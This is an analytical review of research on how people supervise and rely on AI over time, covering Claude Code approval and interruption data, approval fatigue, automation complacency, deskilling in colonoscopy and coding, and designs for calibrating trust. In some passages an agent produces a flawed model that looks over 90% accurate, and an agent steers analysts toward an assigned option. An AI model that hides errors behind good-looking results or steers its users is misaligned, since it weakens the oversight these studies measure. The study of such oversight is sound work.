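### Two readings of the same records

Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users who approve every action in advance rarely need to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users' extra interruptions are a sign that they are still watching.

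The less comforting reading is that experienced users check less, so the agent makes more mistakes and they interrupt more often to correct them. The interruption rate is consistent with both readings. Suppose the agent goes wrong in ten of a new user's 100 turns, and the user stops it in five of them. Later, the same user interrupts nine turns out of 100, each time because of a real mistake. If the agent now goes wrong in 12 turns, the user stops 75% of its mistakes, up from 50%. If it goes wrong in 30, the user stops only 30%.

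Some of the increase could also come just from users switching modes. If users interrupted 1% of turns in sessions where they approved each action and 21% in sessions where they approved none, an increase in automatic sessions from 20% to 40% of the total would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, even if nobody became more or less alert. Anthropic could check its own data for a difference that large between the two modes. If the real difference is smaller, something else must have changed, such as the difficulty of the tasks.

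The size of the increase is also open to interpretation. The technology news site The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is fair for a rise of four percentage points, but the rate nearly doubled. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

Data on why users interrupt agents are also inconclusive. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A correction might prevent a mistake or repair one, and the published breakdown doesn't separate new users from experienced ones.

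Better data would give different results under the two readings:

| What to measure, on tasks of similar difficulty | If experienced users watch for trouble | If they check less |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's mistakes that the user stops | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
| When the user steps in | Soon after the agent goes wrong | After the damage, or never |
| Accepted code that someone later has to undo or repair | No more than before | More than before |

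All three measures require a record of the agent's mistakes that doesn't depend on the user noticing them. In software work, failed tests and the bad changes that programmers reverse provide part of this record. Researchers could also plant mistakes and see who catches them.

Data from Anthropic's staff give some support to the favourable reading, that people learn to supervise AI well. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded, and better models could have produced both changes without anyone learning to supervise well.

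### Approval fatigue

People who keep approving every action may not be checking much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. It reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

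A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts are probably harmless. If 97 out of 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they don't accept everything.

The August article also reports an experiment that tested attention directly. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

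The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains little of the overall failure. If every tester had stayed as alert as those early in a session, about 83% would still have approved the command. Some of the drop may also reflect who reached 50 prompts, since they may have been the people who clicked through fastest from the start. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to support its "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

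If people who approve commands manually catch so few dangerous ones, experienced users may lose little by switching to automatic approval. This makes the rise in automatic approval easier to defend, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more by watching the agent work.

The rise also doesn't necessarily mean that users keep deciding to trust the agent. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Once written, such a rule stays in force even if the agent later becomes less reliable at that kind of command.

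Users who leave the details to an agent may find it hard to keep control of the important decisions. In a randomized trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because chance determined which option it favoured, the merits of the options can't explain such high agreement. The trial doesn't show whether months of experience would make analysts harder to steer.

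### Experienced users of a chatbot

Long-standing users of Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, seem to delegate less to it than newer users do. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), an Economic Index report from March, used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were much less likely to give a bare instruction and leave Claude to carry it out, and more likely to go back and forth with it to improve the result. This contradicted Anthropic's earlier guess that experienced users would automate more.

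Their conversations were also about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap shrank to about three points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company. The gap was about four points when they also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

Claude judged which conversations had succeeded from the text of the conversation alone. A conversation in which the user accepts a plausible wrong answer and leaves satisfied may well look like a success. The four-point gap may therefore mean that experienced users are better at getting what they ask for, but it is little evidence of whether they can tell Claude's right answers from its wrong ones.

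The two Anthropic studies measured different things, which may explain why coding users gave the agent more freedom with experience while chat users were less inclined to delegate. A programmer can skip approvals during a turn and still examine the result and ask for changes, which the Economic Index would count as iteration. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic suggests that the move away from step-by-step approval may be slower where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. People may also use the two products for different work, so that the tasks they hand over completely no longer appear in their chats.

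### Who stays, what they bring and which model they use

Both studies compare people who have different amounts of experience. The differences could come from learning, but there are at least three other explanations.

People who get little from an AI tend to stop using it, so data on experienced users doesn't include them. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically from their first day, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of users who approve everything automatically will rise from 20% to 40%.

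The coding study's most experienced users must have been unusual, because reaching 750 sessions in the five months between the September sign-up date and the study's publication required an average of about five sessions a day. People who sign up early may also differ from later users in lasting ways, such as being more technical.

**Which tasks they bring.** In the Economic Index, the requests that came from the longest-standing users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users more often wanted haikus or sports scores. Comparing people within the same task removed about two of the five points of difference in success. It can't remove differences in difficulty within a task. If experienced users bring harder valuations, the remaining gap understates their skill, and if they have learned to avoid asking Claude for things it does badly, part of the gap comes from their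 choice of problems. (Learning what to avoid is itself a useful lesson about when to rely on an AI.)

Someone may rely more on an AI after six months because the AI has improved. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models and eight working hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6, released only that February, reached in eight. A user who switched from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 could seem nearly twice as productive without having learned anything.

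Anthropic gives one reason to doubt that better models alone explain its coding results. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of turns at the 99.9th percentile grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, instead of jumping with each new model. But users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement in the model could also produce a gradual change in behaviour.

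It is hard to remove all three problems at once, partly because of simple arithmetic:

time since signing up = date of use − date of signing up

The Economic Index used data from a single week, so everyone had access to the same models. But within one week, the people with more experience are always those who signed up earlier, so the comparison can't separate what they learned from how they already differed from people who signed up later. Researchers could instead follow people who signed up in the same month, but those people gain experience as the models improve, which mixes the effects of learning with those of better models. Combining several such groups helps only if researchers make a further assumption, such as that people who joined in March resemble those who joined in April.

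An experiment could avoid the assumption by giving randomly chosen people access months before others, then testing both groups on the same model with the same tasks. It would still have to track the people who gave up.

Outside researchers can't yet follow individual users through Anthropic's data-sharing programme. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), every study draws a new random sample, which helps protect privacy. METR's sample of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations covered the days before and after a model release, which helps show how a new model changes behaviour but not how a person learns. A later Anthropic analysis of Claude Code covered seven months, but its roughly 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

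### Planning deliveries with an AI

Researchers who run their own experiment can decide how good the AI is and bring the same people back. In one such study, from Kahr's thesis *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, participants planned deliveries with an AI's help in four sessions over two weeks. Kahr varied the AI's performance, how she described the AI and how uncertain the task was.

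Across its studies, the thesis concludes that people do not always adapt well when an AI's performance changes, and that trust and reliance develop differently over time, as in Kahr's shorter experiments.

Two weeks is still short, so Kahr also interviewed logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years. Kahr reports in the thesis that social and ethical considerations influence trust and reliance, as does the AI's performance. For example, a planner might override a good route because a driver would find it unfair, which would look like distrust in a record of accepted and rejected routes. Interviews can reveal such reasons, but they too are likely to underrepresent people who left the job or abandoned the tool.

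### Months of practice and a mistaken belief

People can also use AI for months and still be wrong about whether it helps them. The best-known evidence is METR's trial with experienced open-source developers, which ran between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

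According to METR's 2025 paper on the trial, the developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. Their belief hardly changed, although they had done tasks with and without AI and recorded their times.

Developers can find out whether code works by running it, but they can't easily tell whether AI saved them time. They do each task only once, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. Programming tasks also vary enormously in length. If the standard deviation of the times is as large as the average, a developer would need more than 200 tasks with AI and as many without it for a 19% difference to exceed two standard errors.

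The mistake was also an average across developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, found the data compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns, so some of the developers who felt faster may have been right.

The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers no longer consider the trial's results reliable. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

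The true benefit was probably larger than METR measured, because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose 100 tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The average saving is 18.5%. If developers hold back 20 of the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of only about 11%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI.

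METR's *February 2026 progress report* concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially. Some developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they turned down paid work that had to be done without it. Their refusals are weaker evidence of a speedup, because they were acting on the same kind of belief that had been wrong in the first trial.

Developers' beliefs about how much time AI saves them may since have become more modest. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports on surveys by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though the tools almost certainly got better. Developers may have corrected an exaggerated belief, or they may be so used to AI that they no longer compare it with working by hand. The two surveys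 may also have reached different people. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much time AI actually saves the people they survey, and METR's experience suggests that it is getting harder to find developers who will work without AI for long enough.

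## How repeated use changes the person who judges

Some of the developers METR tried to recruit were no longer willing to work without AI. People who stop doing a task unaided may get worse at it. How much they should rely on the AI then changes too, because that depends on their own accuracy as well as the AI's. Repeated use can also change how much effort people put into checking the AI's output.

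Suppose a person working alone gets 85 of 100 two-option questions right, an AI gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. The person follows the AI whenever the two disagree. This is over-reliance, since the AI is right in only 12 of their 29 disagreements. After a year of this, the person is out of practice and would get only 70 right alone. The person now disagrees with the AI on 38 questions, and the AI is right on 24 of them.

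| | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Person's accuracy alone | 85% | 70% |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 41% | 63% |
| Accuracy when always following the AI | 80% | 80% |
| Shortfall from the better of the two alone | 5 points | None |
| Best possible accuracy together | 97% | 94% |

The person behaves exactly as before, yet their over-reliance has disappeared. This is a poor kind of calibration, because their answers are no better and they can no longer improve on the AI's. If the AI is unavailable, they will get 70 questions right instead of 85. They are also less likely to notice if the AI gets worse, since their own answers are now a weaker check on it.

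Losing a skill is sometimes a reasonable trade. Few people regret being slow at long division, because calculators are accurate and nearly always at hand. The loss matters more when people still need the skill to catch an AI's errors or to work without the AI.

### Checking less as a system proves reliable

People can also miss errors they are able to recognise because they have stopped looking, which researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring the tendency, most definitions say that a person is monitoring an automated system, that they check it less often than they should,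 and that performance suffers as a result. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects both experts and novices.

By this definition, checking less is not complacent in itself. Someone with other work to do should pay less attention to a system that hardly ever fails. How much less depends on what errors cost:

expected saving per check = chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of an uncaught error

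Suppose an AI errs once in 200 cases, and a one-minute check catches 90% of its errors. Checking all 200 cases takes 200 minutes, so it saves time only if an uncaught error takes more than 222 minutes to fix. If an error takes two hours to fix, the checks save 108 minutes on average, less than they take. If it takes ten hours, they save 540. A user who stops checking is therefore making a sensible choice when errors take two hours to fix but a bad one when they take ten, although the AI is equally reliable in both situations.

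However, users don't know the error rate in advance. Even if they would recognise every error, about 78% of this AI's users will see none in their first 50 cases, and neither will about 36% of the users of an AI that errs once in 50 cases on average. Checking the second AI is worthwhile when an error would lose the user more than 56 minutes, so people who stop checking after 50 cases without an error may be giving up checks they need.

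Half-hearted checking can take more time than it saves. If a user still spends a minute on each case but catches only 30% of the errors, checking is worthwhile only if an undetected error would lose the user at least about 11 hours. Testers who approved dangerous commands after dozens of harmless prompts may have reached the point where their checks were no longer worthwhile. A user who knows where the AI tends to fail can check more selectively. If all the errors in 200 cases fall in a recognisable tenth of them, checking only that tenth takes 20 minutes instead of 200 and catches just as many errors.

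Whether people check too little is harder to establish. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* calculates which way of dividing attention incurs the smallest penalty in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the calculation above. People with constantly reliable automation monitored it in a way that incurred a larger penalty than the best strategy. Whether they checked too little therefore depends on the penalties that researchers assume. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* also describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. This is hard to explain as a sensible way to save attention, because an unreliable system needs close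 monitoring.

### After the AI is taken away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether a few minutes of AI help affects what people do without it. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and participants had to work on three more problems alone. Everyone could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

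| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with the AI could meet this threshold by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the other group, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a pretest that everyone took without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

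Even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half the gap in each experiment. The AI group must also have made more mistakes on the problems they tried. They can hardly have forgotten fractions in ten minutes, so a more likely explanation is that the other group had just had more practice. Missed practice seems a weaker explanation for the reading results, because answering five questions probably doesn't improve anyone's reading much.

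Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Instant answers may change their sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they can do. If that lowers their self-confidence, they will probably rely on the AI more next time and get even less practice.

The losses in the second experiment were concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. Because people chose how to use the AI, the groups may already have differed. Their pretest scores were similar, but the pretest's three easy questions may not reveal who is inclined to make an effort. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the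 effect lasts or builds up with daily use.

### People who say they depend on AI

People who use AI habitually may also get worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) studied what they call learned dependency, a habit of relying on AI that develops through repeated use. They showed 338 students and 563 online workers a patient's original hospital discharge instructions next to an AI-written version, which was either correct or contained three deliberate errors in important medical details. Participants rated how much they trusted the AI version.

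People trusted the correct versions more on average, but the difference was smaller among those who reported greater dependency. In the student experiment, the gap in trust shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra point of dependency, with both measured on five-point scales. The pattern was the same in the online experiment. Putting key passages in bold made no significant difference. The original was on the same screen, so participants didn't need medical knowledge to find the errors. The more dependent ones may simply have compared the texts less carefully.

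Both experiments randomised only the accuracy of the text and the bold type. Ahmed and colleagues measured dependency with a questionnaire and didn't observe anyone becoming dependent. People who dislike checking details may come to depend on AI for that reason, and would have been poor at this task before they used AI.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

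In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% on examinations done without AI. This drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients in their main comparison had been referred. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

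The results with the AI switched on are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced, though the difference could be chance. In randomised trials, such systems have raised the detection rate by an average of about eight percentage points. If the doctors had become careless only when the AI was off, their rate with it on should have been above 28.4%. Either they were also searching less well with the AI on, or these patients had fewer adenomas to find.

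In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a reply under the same title as the study, accept the fall but describe it as "skill reallocation". Doctors with a reliable AI may spend less effort spotting growths and more on viewing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. A detection rate would not measure improvements in those other tasks, but the patients whose adenomas went unseen would still have been worse off.

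Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside, worried that the study might understate the harm. They cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI assisted them, as though they were waiting for its marks. Replying to the letters, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

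| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the experienced doctors' rate could still have fallen by about five points. The inexperienced doctors also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

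The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the loss would have more to do with attention than with skill.

### Learning the task from the AI

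Using an AI can also make people better at a task. The credit raters described earlier made better first estimates as they saw more of an AI's advice. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own than doctors trained conventionally, but the study compared only six doctors.

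Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced AI, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years anyway, so the study can't show that they learned from the AI.

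If people can learn from an AI, the help that is most useful today may not teach them the most. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. In their model, an algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor uses to estimate a patient's risk. The doctor interprets the results herself, giving each test a weight that may be wrong. Leaving a test out adds the square of its true weight to her expected squared error, while using it adds the square of the difference between her weight and the true one.

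| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if left out | Error if used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor greatly overrates it. For a single patient, the algorithm should recommend only tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for using all three.

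Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If she uses all three tests, her error falls to zero from the second patient on. If she never uses test 1, her error for each of those patients is 0.09. Over two patients, leaving out test 1 is still better, with a total error of 0.1825 against 0.2525. Over three patients, the total without test 1 is 0.2725, while the total with all three tests is still 0.2525, so it is better to teach her test 1's weight by having her use it.

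An adviser may also care less about later patients than about the present one. If each patient counts for a fraction δ of the one before, and the patients keep coming, teaching is better in this example when δ is above 0.64. Noti and colleagues prove that an adviser that cares more about later patients, or has a faster learner, should choose more informative tests. They also prove that the adviser never needs to change its selection. Starting with easy tests and moving on to harder ones brings no advantage, because it delays the benefits of learning the harder ones.

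The proofs assume that the more the doctor uses a test, the closer her weights get to the true ones. In the main analysis, the algorithm also knows her beliefs and how fast she learns. Real users often get no feedback that would correct them. The doctor in the model also has to make every estimate herself, whereas many of Liu and colleagues' participants could finish a problem by copying the answer. Users may learn very little from an AI that gives them finished work, even when the work is good.

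### Expertise and delegation

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a technology company use an AI agent for a 30-minute data-science task. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that didn't record who had left, a gap noted in the instructions. Unless the participant intervened, the agent invented a "likely to leave" label from some of the data and then predicted the label from the same data. The resulting model looked more than 90% accurate but was useless for predicting who would leave.

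Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of them did not notice that theirs had this flaw. The researchers also rated how much of the decision-making each participant had kept. People who kept more of it completed less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) but could explain the work better afterwards (+0.73). The time limit accounts for part of this trade-off, because time spent understanding the data left less for building the model. Job applicants given the same task had several days.

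According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence is weak. Work by participants with a good understanding scored 62% for validity, compared with 51% for the rest, and the difference was not significant. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypothesis-generating.

Experts more often than novices left the task incomplete so they could examine the data and question the agent's choices. The only two people who noticed or deliberately avoided the flaw were experienced data scientists. One of them understood everything he had done but completed only an eighth of the task. Other experts delegated as freely as the novices did, and three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One handed the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before he could review the result. Expertise protected people only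 if they used it to check the agent's work. Among participants who built a model, four of six experts and seven of nine novices missed the flaw.

Participants who had trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, although their work was no better. Novices also overestimated how much control they kept. Before the session, they rated their usual involvement when working with AI on a five-point scale, and the researchers rated their actual involvement about one point lower on average. The experts' self-ratings were close to the researchers' ratings. The task was unfamiliar to many of the novices, so they may keep more control in their normal work. Only four of the 20 participants changed their self-rating after the session.

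## Ways to help people recalibrate

Outcome feedback has the clearest effect on how much people rely on an AI, but in ordinary use people often learn the right answer late or never. General warnings to be sceptical have been a poor substitute. Designers can also change the evidence users see with each answer, when advice appears, or how the assistant behaves towards a particular user. Any of these can change how often people follow an AI without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

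### Explanations and confidence figures

Explanations often raise acceptance without improving judgement, as they did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The best group in that study saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input, but made appropriate decisions in only 66.9% of cases. Its members would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people explanations with showing them the probability an AI gave to each possible answer. In one experiment, 100 students solved ten visual puzzles. In another, 80 students answered ten verbal logic questions from the LSAT, an American law-school entrance test. The AI was right on six of the ten problems in both experiments. The table compares students who read a language model's explanation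 with those who saw the probabilities.

| Support | Visual puzzles: followed right answers | Visual puzzles: corrected wrong answers | Logic: followed right answers | Logic: corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected about twice as many of the AI's errors. But the test across all four kinds of support in that experiment just missed significance (p = .055), so it does not establish that probabilities protect people better. The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, and one model's errors may have been easier to spot. To correct an error, students had to find the right answer among eight, and those without AI solved only about a quarter of these puzzles. Some students who failed to correct the AI may have doubted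 its answer but been unable to find a better one.

Explanations worked best on the logic questions. Students who read them got 72.5% right, compared with 47.0% for those who saw probabilities and 60% for the AI alone. Readers can check a verbal argument step by step against a verbal problem, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to use. The probabilities were also less informative here because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Whatever its format, an aid seems to help when it looks different for wrong answers than for right ones.

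People are poor judges of whether an AI has helped them. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students saw the AI's answer to each puzzle and then an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation barely changed their accuracy but made them more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, by contrast, the type of explanation had no effect on confidence, while the AI's stated certainty had a small effect.

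Showing uncertainty in more detail can also discourage people from checking answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people a language model's answers to eight hard medical questions, half of them wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more. A diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Neither display reliably improved accuracy.

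Telling people about a specific weakness in an AI before they use it may work better than a general warning. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some had first learned that rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Their ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance more closely, though the disclosure may simply have lowered ratings that were too high. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants didn't know the true diagnoses.

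### Changing when advice appears

Kokje and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's help in face-matching experiments. In one, people saw the AI's verdict on a pair of photographs only if they pressed a key, which they did for 26.5% of pairs. Performance on pairs the AI got right was worse than when every verdict was shown. It was somewhat better on pairs the AI got wrong, but that difference was not significant.

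In another experiment, people always saw the AI's verdict but had to ask for its similarity score for the two faces. Those who asked then followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that people ask for advice when they are undecided and for a similarity score when they already doubt the advice.

They conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The third experiment, described earlier, fits this conclusion less well. It showed the AI's advice only when that advice contradicted a person's first answer, so people who already agreed with the AI never saw it. The lower acceptance rate therefore leaves out the people most inclined to side with the AI. Counting errors across all decisions gives a different result.

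| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the AI's mistake unprompted and saw no advice | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

By this count, people rejected correct advice less often when it was delayed, but the number of final answers that shared the AI's mistake rose from 21 to 28. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Each person judged 120 to 160 pairs in these experiments but received no feedback. The results therefore show how timing affects many separate decisions, but give little evidence of whether people learn from the arrangement.

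### An assistant that responds to trust

Delaying advice for everyone treats trusting and doubtful users alike. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that changes its behaviour when a user's trust is very high or very low. Laypeople each answered 30 school science questions, and doctors diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

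These trust ratings predicted what people did on the next problem when their first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Across the experiments, trust and the switch rate correlated at about 0.80 to 0.95, far above the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found between trust scores and agreement. One reason is that Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged the decisions made at each trust score, which removes most of the variation. They also pooled data from different people, so part of the pattern may come from doctors who were sceptical throughout rather than from changes in any one doctor's trust.

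When trust fell below 5, the adaptive assistant added a short argument for its answer and made the user wait 15 seconds before deciding. When trust rose above 8, it kept its answer but added a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. In a separate test, it responded to high trust with a 10-second pause instead of a counter-explanation.

Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, depending on the task and the AI. Counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Both made decisions at those moments more accurate. The pause also helped, but telling people the AI was "thinking" when trust was low did not. Always giving supporting explanations helped less than giving them only when trust was low, and it made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

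The researchers repeated the test on science questions with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1, and 30 people in each group. These figures cover problems where the person and the model initially disagreed.

| | Same advice throughout | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Rejected right advice when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
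| Accepted wrong advice when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

In this version, the user saw a counter-explanation only if at least one of the model's ten attempts at the question had reached the other answer.

These gains are less certain than they seem because the assistant's explanations can also change trust. People in the two groups may therefore have reached high or low trust at different points and for different reasons, so comparisons of only those moments are not fully randomised. Some people also contributed many more of these moments than others. When the researchers averaged each person's results first, the trends were similar, but most comparisons of low-trust or high-trust moments included fewer than ten people.

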